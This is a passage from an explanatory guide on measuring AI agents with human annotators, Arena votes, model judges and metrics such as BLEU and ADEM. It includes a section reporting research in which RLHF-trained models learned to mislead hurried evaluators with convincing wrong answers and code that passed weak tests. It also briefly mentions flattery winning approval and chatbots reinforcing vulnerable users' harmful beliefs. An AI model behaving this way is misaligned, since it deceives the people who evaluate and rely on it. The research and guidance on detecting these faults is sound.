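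Lee reports that allowing for correlation within prompts made no difference on Arena. But almost every prompt there appeared only once for a given pair of models, so there was almost no such correlation to find. Chen and colleagues allowed for correlation within weeks, since votes cast in the same week may share an influence such as a news event or a change to the site. In their analysis of "both are bad" votes, this raised the standard error of the main estimate from 0.07 to 0.18. They studied a different outcome, so the size of the effect may not carry over to win rates, but the result is still a good reason to collect judgments of both agents on the same days.

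### First place, and close relatives

Near-ties at the top of a leaderboard make first place unstable. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) fitted a ranking to 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models and searched for the most influential votes. Removing five of those votes changed which model came first, and so did reversing three. The study built on earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who had removed small numbers of votes.

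This sounds alarming, but the researchers chose those votes for their effect. Random changes barely moved the overall order. They also applied a stricter test, in which the lower of two neighbouring models had to overtake the other so clearly that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. That took about 13 times as many changes on average, across several datasets. The sensible reading is that the top two models were practically tied, and that a rank without a confidence interval hides this. (Developers who privately test many variants and publish only the best distort the rankings in a different way, which a later section covers.)

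*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) shows that inferring the odds between two versions of a model from their leaderboard scores, instead of comparing them directly, underestimates the difference. In 1.8 million Arena votes, decisive votes between versions of one model were more lopsided than the Bradley–Terry scores predicted, by a factor of 1.37 on the log-odds scale. For models of different sizes from the same generation, the factor was 1.26. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

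One explanation is that similar answers leave voters with only a few details to compare, so whichever answer is better on those details wins more reliably. The votes are consistent with this explanation but can't prove it. The effect had the same direction in a smaller set of votes from 2025, but the estimate for each kind of relative was too imprecise to be conclusive on its own.

A factor of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into about 57%, which cuts the number of decisive votes needed from 1,052 to about 540. The saving in total votes is a little smaller because voters call more ties between related models. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes typically estimated the win rate between two related models to within 3 points. An estimate built from votes against other opponents stayed 2.5 points off however many votes it used. If agents A and B are two versions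 of the same model, the manager should compare them with each other and ignore their scores against third parties. The effect barely changes the leaderboard's order because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models.

### Choosing which prompts to use

Rating only the messages where the agents differ most can reduce the number of judgments needed. Suppose 40% of the help desk's messages are so simple that both agents always answer them acceptably. On the remaining 60%, A must then succeed 50% of the time and B 41.7%. Detecting this 8.3-point gap takes about 750 ratings per agent instead of 1,840. Multiplying the gap by 60% gives the five-point difference that customers would experience.

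This works if the manager already knows which messages are simple. If she doesn't, she must use some of her judgments to find out, and Lee argues that this is rarely worthwhile. Lee divides prompts into types, each with its own share of the traffic and its own preference margin. If the evaluator gives one type less than its share of the judgments, the whole difference between the models may lie in that type. Lee proves that, in the worst case, no way of dividing up the judgments does substantially better than allocating them in proportion to each type's traffic. The proof doesn't apply if the manager has good reason to think the difference lies in particular types.

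Lee also tested a two-stage method, which collects a few judgments on every type and then puts the rest into the types with the largest apparent margins. In simulations, it helped when a few types held most of the difference, and hurt when the difference was spread evenly, because the first stage used up judgments. It produced no average gain when Lee replayed real Arena votes. On MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of prompts and several judgments of each, the average chance of detecting a difference rose only from 6.7% to 8.1%. Both figures are close to the test's 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that it finds a difference between identical models. The method also picks types with large margins in either direction, so the help desk can't infer from a difference on the selected messages which agent serves customers better overall.

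Lee is more optimistic about curated prompts, a fixed set chosen in advance to test particular abilities, because a narrower set should produce more consistent verdicts. With a wide mix, each model wins on some prompts and the overall win rate moves towards one half. Among model pairs on both platforms, verdicts varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena as on MT-Bench. In samples of 100 judgments, the median MT-Bench win rate was 9.3 standard errors from one half, against 6.1 on Arena.

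The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. Almost every Arena prompt received a single vote per pair of models, so the analysis cannot separate a voter's whim from a real difference between prompts, and it counts both as variation between prompts. It could separate them on MT-Bench, and combining them there too reduces the ratio from 1.5 to roughly 1.3. Lee also writes that margins are larger on MT-Bench, but the paper's summary gives a median of 0.285 there and 0.321 on Arena. With a margin of 0.285, a sample of 100 judgments would be about 7 standard errors from one half, not the reported 9.3. The comparison also covers only 15 pairs of models on MT-Bench. Three of these are nearly tied, with a median margin of 0.037, which would take nearly 1,900 judgments per pair to resolve.

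Curating prompts probably helps when it removes messages that both agents handle equally well, as in the help-desk example. But the result then applies only to the chosen prompts, and a margin of 0.15 on a curated set may shrink to 0.05 on the shop's real traffic. Lee warns against using margins from curated benchmarks to plan an evaluation on open-ended ones.

### From judgments to hours

With three raters per conversation and 1,840 conversations for each of two agents, the help desk needs 11,040 ratings. *F-Actor* (Züfle, Klejch et al., 2026) used 720 ratings, from 12 annotators who each rated 60 machine-generated spoken dialogues, with three annotators per dialogue. They rated how well each dialogue followed a given story, and the average scores were 4.17 out of 5 for the original dialogues and 3.00 and 2.68 for two versions of the model. The help desk needs about 15 times as many ratings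 because it is looking for a much subtler difference.

If reading and rating a short conversation takes a minute, the whole job takes 184 hours. At the $12 an hour that Zheng's team paid, wages come to about $2,200. Twelve annotators could finish in a little over 15 hours each, so they might meet the Friday deadline if they are already trained and the manager starts on Monday. If the conversations are long, or annotators have to look up the returns policy each time, three minutes is a more realistic guess and the total rises to 552 hours.

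Using three raters for everything is an expensive choice. The second and third verdicts on a conversation partly repeat the first, so a given number of ratings measures an acceptance rate more precisely when it is spread over more conversations. The manager could have most conversations rated once and a few hundred rated by all three annotators, which is enough to measure agreement. (Annotators' mistakes raise the required sample too, as do those of a model judge, and a later section calculates by how much.)

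Most of the work comes from repeating the evaluation, because each result applies only to the two versions tested. If either vendor ships an update every two weeks and the shop tests each one, 184 hours becomes nearly 4,800 hours a year. According to Chen and colleagues, a new top-rated model appeared on Arena in November 2023, and others followed in April, May, July and August 2024. The gaps between them ranged from 20 days to about five months. If an evaluation takes two months, both agents may have been replaced by the time the shop learns which was better.

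### Voters who become harder to please

Verdicts can also go out of date even when the agents haven't changed. Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test of the kind of drift that Smith's team saw in its absolute ratings.

The researchers needed models that stayed the same while people kept judging them. Many models on Arena were fixed versions, either dated releases such as gpt-4-0613, which the vendor promised not to alter, or models whose weights the developer had published. They kept the 1,260,967 votes comparing two such models, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, and dropped votes involving names like "gemini-pro" that could refer to a changing model. They compared votes on each pair of models only with other votes on the same pair, so a change over time can't come from better models joining the site.

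Within the same pair, the share of voters who said both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs met often in both 2023 and 2024, and that share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% over an average of about five months.

The figure of 1.71 points a month mostly describes 2024, when voters cast 92% of these votes. Month-by-month estimates show a total rise of 17.8 points in the fifteen months after May 2023, or about 1.2 a month. Pairs that stayed on the site for at least six months also showed a slower rise, of 1.10 points a month. The rise itself is much more certain than its exact speed.

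Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes hardly changed between May 2023 (19.4%) and August 2024 (20.6%), even though the models improved. A typical model from the end of that period would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from the beginning. Anyone tracking only the acceptance rate would have missed this improvement.

The researchers tried to explain the rise without any change in the voters' standards:

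| Possible cause | Votes examined | Rise per month (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People asked harder questions | Easy, single-turn prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Vendors quietly altered the models | Models with published weights | 2.12 |
| | Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the voting page | Trend within periods when the page stayed the same | 1.03 |
| Stricter people joined the site | Same voter, followed for at least a month | 1.90 |
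| | Same voter, same pair of models, at least a month apart | 2.30 |

The rise remained in every test, but the test of whether harder questions explain it is the weakest. The log contains no prompts, only tags for features such as language and difficulty, and these explain about 2% of the variation in votes. Harder questions that the tags missed could account for some of the trend. But the researchers calculate that, if the unrecorded features were as closely tied to the trend as the recorded ones, all the features together would have to explain about 23% of the variation in votes to remove the trend entirely.

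Comparing voters with themselves is more convincing, because a change in who votes can't explain the result. But the site identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a household or an office, and the comparison on the same pair of models covers only 1,292 addresses.

Later newcomers were stricter too. On the same pair of models, the chance that a person's first recorded vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points for each month later they joined. Voters who had just seen a better model were no harsher in their next vote, so a single strong answer didn't seem to raise their standards. Chen and colleagues think people's standards rise slowly as they get used to better AI, on Arena and elsewhere. This is plausible, but the models' average quality rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit equally well. Voters may also have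 become better at spotting faults without demanding more.

### Why win rates aged better

Voters' choices between the two answers were more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, and the data rule out a change of more than about 2 points in either direction over the seven and a half months. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points in the same period. Voters can choose the better answer without applying their own standard of what is good enough, which is probably why a rising standard didn't affect their choices.

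The result can't safely be applied to 2023. In the first few months of the data, when votes were few and covered a small set of early models, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points, and it never returned to its starting level. The share is also an average over many pairs, so opposite changes in individual pairs could cancel out. The log ends on 14 August 2024, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether standards have kept rising since then or levelled off.

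If the help desk's acceptance rate was 70% for A in March and 65% for B in May, the difference could come entirely from annotators becoming stricter. To correct for this, the shop has to measure its own drift rather than use Arena's, because Arena's voters are AI enthusiasts and a "both are bad" vote judges two answers at once.

### Keeping a fixed reference

One way to measure drift is to have the same thing rated in every round. Chen and colleagues did this with 18 of the frozen models, each of which had received many votes over at least four months. Seventeen showed a significant rise in "both are bad", so anyone tracking each model separately would have concluded that nearly all of them were getting worse. For each model, the researchers then estimated the monthly drift using only pairs that didn't include it, and subtracted that drift from the model's own results. The average rise fell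 from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, though three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall.

The shop could save a set of messages and replies in March and mix them, unlabelled, into the annotators' work in May. Saved replies are a stricter reference than frozen models, which still receive new questions each month. If annotators accepted 60% of the saved replies in March and 55% in May, the drop would suggest that their standards had risen. Adding five points to B's score to correct for this would bring it to 70%, the same as A's.

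The correction also has sampling error. With 200 saved replies and two independent rounds, the estimated drift has a standard deviation of about 5 points, as large as the gap the manager wants to measure. Using the same replies in both rounds reduces this error, because chance differences in the choice of replies cancel out, but a reference set of a few dozen would still be far too small to detect such a gap. If the March version of A is still available, it is simpler to run it again in May and have the same annotators rate both agents together.

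References are more useful when the old agent is gone, or when the shop wants to follow one agent over a year. They also show whether the acceptance rate fell because the agent got worse or because the annotators became stricter. If A's rate drops from 70% to 60% and the rate for the saved replies drops by the same amount, A hasn't deteriorated, and it would be a mistake to complain to the vendor about a faulty update. But if the annotators' standards have risen along with the customers', more customers are now dissatisfied with A, and the manager may still want to replace it. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the raw and corrected scores.

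## Checking which faults annotators can detect

Having annotators rate a saved set of replies again can show that they have become stricter, but not whether they ever noticed the faults that matter. If every annotator misses the same fault, adding more annotators will not correct the result.

### Why a larger panel doesn't help

Suppose some of the help desk's bad replies misstate the returns policy fluently and politely, and annotators who haven't read the policy accept them. Out of 100 replies each, A gives 30 bad ones, 5 of which misstate the policy this way, and B gives 35, 15 of which do. 75% of A's replies and 80% of B's look acceptable to the annotators. Each annotator also makes random mistakes on 10% of replies.

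| Annotators per reply | Verdicts that random slips reverse | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | B by 4.0 points |
| Three, majority vote | 2.8% | B by 4.7 points |
| Nine, majority vote | 0.1% | B by 5.0 points |
| *True difference* | | *A by 5.0 points* |

Voting removes random slips but not policy errors, so a larger panel only makes the shop more confident in the wrong agent. Cohen's kappa doesn't reveal these errors, because annotators who all accept the same false statement agree with each other.

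Majority voting can make annotators miss a fault more often. If each annotator independently accepts 65% of the replies with a certain fault, a majority of three will accept 72% of them.

### Claims the annotator can't check

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested which faults crowdworkers notice. One group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, and another scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by models of that time. To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers included outputs that answered a different prompt. Workers rated these below the output beside them more than 97% of the time.

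The crowdworkers were much less reliable on facts. In a second experiment, the researchers carefully annotated 300 examples for each kind of error and compared their labels with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers underestimated how often outputs contained factual errors or misrepresented information in the request. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased, since they knew what they were testing for. Factual errors also had little effect on the overall quality scores, which fell most when a model refused to answer. An annotator can therefore notice a factual error without her overall score reflecting it.

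Asking about each kind of error separately doesn't fully solve the problem. Crowdworkers marked the off-topic outputs as less factual and more self-contradictory, though neither quality should depend on which prompt the worker saw. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and then find faults to match it.

### Checks that take longer than the task allows

An annotator may be able to check a claim but not have the time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was right. They also saw which answer a model had chosen and its argument for that answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take roughly 15 minutes to read. In a second task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide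 whether a model's program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. An automatic scorer usually provides the ratings instead of people. For the questions, the researchers tried two scorers, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the scorer ran two simple tests.

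| Task and scorer | Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | After | All verdicts that were wrong, before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

A coin toss would give the wrong verdict 50% of the time. Lack of effort doesn't explain these results, because evaluators earned $3 instead of $1.50 for each question they judged correctly, and they used the full three minutes. People are also capable of doing the task, since the answer key came from three to five people per question, working without a time limit.

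On the programming task, evaluators also tended to make the same mistakes. Their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another's but at only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between their verdicts would have been only about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. One likely reason is that they checked programs in similar ways. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark used 34. After RLHF, some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

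Researchers disagree about why the outputs became more convincing. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, which left 86–88% of the questions unanswerable from what the model saw. The scorer saw no passage. Under these conditions, a model can learn only to sound right. When they restored the passages for the version with Arena votes, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer setup but the passages still cut, accuracy barely rose above chance, though it no longer fell as the scorer's ratings went up.

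Wen's team defended the setup in a reply that appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They said that developers often shorten texts in training and that real annotators can't check long articles either.

Chandna and colleagues make the stronger argument. A model that can't see the passage is a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does, so we shouldn't assume the increases in the table are typical. But their critique is about how the model was trained, and nobody has repeated the human study. Even before RLHF, evaluators accepted 30–47% of wrong outputs, which is a problem for anyone who relies on quick verdicts.

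For the help desk, the remedy is to time a proper check before setting the pay, since payment per reply discourages careful checking.

### Tone, length and flattery

When checking is hard, annotators may judge by how a reply sounds. In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write cautiously or authoritatively, and in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the writing was assertive and fewer when it was cautious. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers labelled fewer. An update that only makes an agent sound more confident could therefore make it look more accurate.

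Overall quality scores correlated with ratings of assertiveness (0.68). This doesn't prove that people reward confidence, since better outputs may also sound more confident. The comparison with the researchers' labels is stronger evidence, because it shows that tone affected which errors people reported.

Annotators may also use length as a shortcut for judging quality. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions in which readers preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The study's researchers attributed this to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. Readers still preferred the human answers more often, so style didn't override everything else. Flattery can also win approval, as users' reactions to a version of GPT-4o showed in 2025 (discussed in a later section).

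People also choose winners when there is almost nothing to judge. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed 135,634 votes cast on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) from April to July 2025. More than 1,000 prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there". The two replies often barely differed, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% across all prompts. Jung and colleagues regard these choices as arbitrary. Arbitrary votes would mostly cancel out, but if most voters prefer, say, the warmer greeting, their votes will consistently favour one model for a quality that nobody meant to measure. Greetings were only about 1% of the prompts, so the effect on this leaderboard is probably small, but the same could happen wherever annotators can't tell which reply is better.

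### Faults that show only across turns

Some faults, such as asking twice for the order number, can't be seen in a single reply. Conversations long enough to contain them are common. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 138,000 conversations from 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories. The conversations averaged 6.0 turns, counting a user's message and the reply as one turn. A minority of very long conversations probably raises the average.

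Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) introduced a test called SIM-VAIL in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. A language model plays a user with a psychological vulnerability, such as mania or depression, and an aim, such as having a false belief confirmed. It talks with a chatbot for up to ten turns, and a model judge scores the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). The researchers ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots.

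Concern rose as conversations went on, especially with users who showed signs of mania or psychosis. Replies that seemed supportive on their own could gradually reinforce a harmful belief. But the average score of a conversation's exchanges correlated at 0.87 with the score for the whole conversation, so rating single exchanges still identified most of the worse conversations. Rating single exchanges may not work as well for detecting contradictions and repetition.

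### Annotators who ask a language model

An annotator working at home can paste each reply into a chatbot and copy its verdict. If several annotators use the same chatbot, the shop pays them all for one chatbot's verdicts. Their agreement also rises, which makes the labels look more reliable. If the shop later uses these labels to test a model judge based on the same chatbot, the judge's score will be inflated because the labels came from the same model.

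The chatbot may miss as much as a hurried person, or more. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gave two models scientific manuscripts with 145 verified errors. They found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review and 22.2% when told to verify the content, so asking a chatbot for its opinion clearly doesn't ensure that it checks carefully. Pixtral-Large caught about 70% of invalid statistical claims under the ordinary request, while Qwen2.5-VL caught at most 3% of contradictions between numbers. Today's strongest models would probably do better than these two, and manuscripts are harder to check than help-desk replies.

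The manager can forbid annotators from using a chatbot to make their judgments, pay them enough to read the dialogues themselves, and look for annotators whose verdicts match one chatbot's much more closely than they match other people's. None of these measures is foolproof, but testing which faults annotators can detect is useful whether or not some of them cheat.

### Specialists as a remedy

Specialists should be better at catching errors that take knowledge to recognise. Weilnhammer and colleagues hired 27 doctors in Britain and the United States and checked their licences. The researchers chose 375 exchanges from the SIM-VAIL conversations, each made up of a user's message and the chatbot's reply. They picked similar numbers from each of the judge's ten score levels and included a spread of chatbots and types of user. The doctors rated the reply's safety from 1 to 10 without seeing the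 judge's score or the chatbot's name. They gave 488 ratings, with 270 exchanges rated once, 97 twice and 8 three times.

After the researchers adjusted for each doctor's overall harshness, two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at 0.41. A doctor's rating and the automated judge's correlated at 0.49. The researchers conclude that the automated ratings were at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment.

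This is fair if it means one doctor's judgment. If every pair of doctors had a correlation of 0.41, the average of two doctors' ratings would correlate at 0.49 with a third doctor's, so the judge predicted a doctor's opinion about as well as the average of two colleagues' ratings would. However, the estimate of agreement between doctors comes from only 104 exchanges and is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.56. The sampling also favoured the judge, because spreading exchanges evenly across its scores includes more extreme cases than an ordinary sample would, which tends to raise correlations with those scores.

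The doctors weren't necessarily specialists in mental health, since only ten disclosed a specialty and none of these was a psychiatrist. They also saw only single exchanges and spent about 80 seconds on each. A psychiatrist who co-wrote the study rated 270 whole conversations and agreed with the judge more closely than the doctors did, with an intraclass correlation of 0.73 (1 means the scores match exactly). This may be because of his expertise, because he saw whole conversations, or because he had helped design the test.

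HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, provides a much larger sample. Physicians judged whether a model's answer to a health question met a written criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalyzed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians, usually two per case. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. About 77% of the verdicts were favourable, so two physicians would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, which makes κ a little under 0.4. Borgohain and Mariathas report that OpenAI's team found its model grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians roughly as well as physicians agreed with each other.

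Matching experts more closely to the cases they judge may not reduce disagreement much. Physicians didn't agree more on cases within their own specialty, though this was a weak test because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they judged. Giving annotators clearer and more complete conversations looks more promising. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked context or contained an ambiguous phrase as when nothing was uncertain. They were no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, though.

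Agreement among specialists doesn't measure how many faults they catch. Neither group of physicians worked from an answer key, and two physicians who agree that a reply is safe may have missed the same danger. Measuring how many faults they catch requires knowing in advance which replies are bad.

### Model-written critiques and fact-checking tools

Another remedy is to have a model point out possible faults and let people decide which are real. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) did this with summaries that people had already checked for factual errors. The researchers told the model to suggest too many errors rather than too few. After annotators filtered the suggestions, the number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the earlier annotators had passed as consistent with the source, 128 contained an error. The original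 labels had covered at most 76% of the errors now known, and both the people and the model may have missed others.

A review takes less work if it covers only the cases where a person and a model disagree. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) did this for 46 texts about the minimum wage that GPT-4o or o3-mini had classified differently from the annotators. Many of the apparent model errors turned out to be annotator errors, and in a few cases both were wrong. However, according to the study, nobody had checked the cases where the models and the annotators agreed.

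That gap could be large at the help desk. Suppose annotators miss 60% of false policy statements and a model misses 50%. If they miss them independently, both miss 30%. If the annotators miss every statement that the model misses, both miss 50%. Reviewing disagreements can't show which case applies, because reviewers never see the errors that both miss.

A model that flags many replies as faulty will also flag some good ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies misstate the policy, and the model flags 40 of these along with 10% of the other 950. Of its 135 flags, 95 are then false. If annotators accept one in five of the false flags, they will mark 19 good replies as bad. They may accept false flags if they can't check the policy themselves. In the study of summaries, annotators sometimes couldn't tell whether a suggested error was real.

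The shop should require each critique to quote the sentence of the policy that the reply contradicts. Comparing two sentences is much easier than searching for an error, and an annotator can reject a bad critique in seconds. A fact-checking tool can help in the same way if it shows its evidence. For a help desk, the most useful one may be a searchable copy of the policy and order records. Annotators should record a verdict before they see the critique. Otherwise the manager can't tell whether it helped them or just persuaded them. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on this kind of assistance hadn't tested it on errors that mislead people, which are the ones annotators most need help catching.

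### Planting known faults

The most direct way to find out what annotators miss is to give them replies whose faults are already known. The manager can do this in the same batch as the real evaluation:

1. List the faults that would change the decision, such as a false policy statement, a wrong address or a repeated question.
2. Take replies that somebody with the policy and plenty of time has confirmed are good. Add one fault to each, without changing the tone or length.
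3. Add some real faults from customer complaints, because invented ones may be easier to spot.
4. Include confirmed good replies too, to measure how often annotators raise false alarms.
5. Tell annotators that some replies are tests, but don't label them. Keep them to perhaps a tenth of the work, so that annotators don't start expecting faults everywhere.
6. Leave the test replies out of the agents' scores, and report the detection rate for each kind of fault separately.

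To test faults that span several turns, she should plant them in whole conversations and show annotators as much context as they get in the real evaluation. If annotators see only single replies there, they can't detect contradictions with earlier turns, so she can record that detection rate as zero without running the test.

Each fault needs a separate detection rate because an average depends mostly on which faults the manager chose to plant. Hosking and colleagues planted an easy fault in their attention check, and the crowdworkers would have looked excellent if the researchers had run no other test.

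Weilnhammer and colleagues had a chatbot write replies that showed either very low or very high risk, then tested the model judge on them. The judge scored the riskier of two such replies higher about 98% of the time. The doctors didn't take this test, so it can't show whether they would have done better or worse. The replies also came from the two ends of the scale, where mistakes are least likely.

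Forty examples of each fault are enough for a rough answer. The standard deviation of the measured rate is then at most 8 percentage points, which separates a rate of 90% from one of 40%. Even if annotators catch all 40, the true rate could be as low as about 93%. The manager's results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Planted fault | Caught by an individual annotator | Caught by a majority of three |
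|---|---|---|
| Answers a different question | 97% | 100% |
| Asks for the order number twice | 70% | 78% |
| Misstates the returns policy | 25% | 25% |

The faults in the last two rows need different remedies. The majority caught 78% of the repeated questions, the rate expected if annotators miss them independently, so a group will catch more of them than a single annotator. If annotators also missed false policy statements independently, the majority would catch only 16%. It caught 25%, which means that annotators tend to catch the same ten statements, perhaps the most absurd ones, and miss the same thirty. Hiring more annotators won't change this, so the manager should give them the policy and more time, then plant a new set of false statements.

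If the rate stays low, she can still use their ratings of clarity or tone, but someone else must check what the agents say about returns. In the example at the start of this section, that check would reveal B's 15 false policy statements per 100 replies, and the shop would choose A.

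## Choosing an automatic evaluator and comparing it with people

The shop can't pay annotators to check every reply against the returns policy after every update, so the manager wants a program to do most of the scoring. Before relying on one, she has to check how closely its scores match careful people's judgments. The usual way of measuring this can make a poor evaluator look good.

### How a reply becomes a number

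Suppose a customer writes "My kettle leaks, can I return it?" and an employee has written the reference reply "Yes, you can return it within 30 days". The agent answers "Yes, you can send it back for free".

For BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, four of the eight words in the agent's reply occur in the reference (yes, you, can, it), and so do two of its seven pairs of neighbouring words (yes you, you can). BLEU-2, the version that stops at pairs, is the geometric mean of these two shares:

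$$\text{BLEU-2} = \sqrt{\tfrac{4}{8} \times \tfrac{2}{7}} \approx 0.38$$

BLEU also penalises replies shorter than the reference, but here both have eight words. The more common BLEU-4 also counts runs of three and four words. The two replies share no run of four words, so the BLEU-4 score is zero unless the program adds a small constant.

Other reference-based metrics use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers, so "return" and "send back" should count as close. The simplest version averages the embeddings of all the words in each reply and measures the angle between the two averages. But opposites also occur in similar contexts, so "No, you can't return it" may score well too.

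ADEM, a trained metric from 2017, converts the conversation so far, the reference and the agent's reply into vectors **c**, **r** and **r̂**, and calculates

$$\text{fit} = \mathbf{c} \cdot M\hat{\mathbf{r}}, \qquad \text{resemblance} = \mathbf{r} \cdot N\hat{\mathbf{r}}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\text{fit} + \text{resemblance} - \alpha}{\beta}$$

Fit is large when the reply suits the conversation, and resemblance is large when the reply is close to the reference. Training adjusts the matrices M and N until the scores are close to human ratings, and the constants α and β put the scores on a scale of 1 to 5.

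A model judge outputs a rating, such as 4. The program can use that number directly, or it can average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If 3 had a probability of 10%, 4 had 60% and 5 had 30%, the weighted score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. Weighted scoring can separate the many replies that would all get a 4 from direct scoring.

None of these calculations shows whether returns are actually free. Of the four evaluators, the model judge is the easiest to adapt to check this, because the shop can put its returns policy in the prompt.

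### Agreement on replies and agreement on agents

To validate an evaluator, researchers usually collect human ratings of some replies and calculate how strongly the evaluator's scores correlate with them. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. Spearman's correlation and Kendall's τ use only the order of the scores. Kendall's τ is the share of reply pairs that the evaluator and the people put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.56 means they agree on the order of 78% of pairs.

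Researchers can correlate the scores of single replies, or average the scores for each agent first and correlate the averages. The results can be very different, as in this invented example with four replies from each of three agents:

| Agent | Human ratings | Average | Evaluator's scores for the same replies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Middling | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 3 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5 |
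| Strong | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 4 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.6 |

The correlation is 1 across the three agents' average scores, 0.24 across the twelve replies, and zero within any one agent. The evaluator's errors on single replies cancel out in the averages, so the manager can use it to rank the agents. She can't use it to find an agent's bad replies, so it won't show her which customers got a wrong answer.

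A wide spread of agents also makes an evaluator look more accurate than it is. Suppose its score for an agent typically misses the agent's true acceptance rate by 5 points in either direction. If the agents range from very poor to excellent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation across agents is 20/√(20² + 5²) = 0.97. The correlation falls to 0.45 among agents as close together as A and B, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The evaluator is equally accurate in both cases, and it would rank B above A about one time in four.

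Disagreement between annotators lowers the correlation an evaluator can reach. If two annotators' ratings correlate at 0.4, even an evaluator that reproduced the average opinion of a huge panel would correlate with one annotator's ratings at only √0.4, or about 0.63. An evaluator's correlation with human ratings can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the agreement between people on the same replies.

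### Word overlap fails its test

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared word-overlap and embedding metrics with human ratings. The study used 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a collection of technical discussions about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five replies, ranging from a random message from another conversation to a reply a person wrote for the study. Computer science volunteers rated every reply from 1 to 5. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each metric and their ratings.

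| | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the volunteers against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

With only 100 replies per column, each low figure could be off by about 0.2, so the test can't rank the metrics. It does show that all of them were far worse than people, even though the replies included random messages that should have been easy to mark down. BLEU-4 was above a billionth for only four replies, because the others shared no four-word sequence with the reference.

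BLEU also depended on length. Single-word BLEU averaged 0.17 when the reply and the reference had similar lengths and 0.10 when they didn't, but the volunteers rated both groups about the same.

The researchers also showed how such a metric can mislead someone who doesn't check it against people's judgments. On the Ubuntu data, the embedding average gave one agent 0.650 and a simpler one 0.571, each with a margin of error of 0.003. The small margin only indicates that another sample of replies would give similar scores. It doesn't show that the first agent's replies were better, because the scores on this data had no detectable relation to quality.

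### ADEM and the scrambled replies

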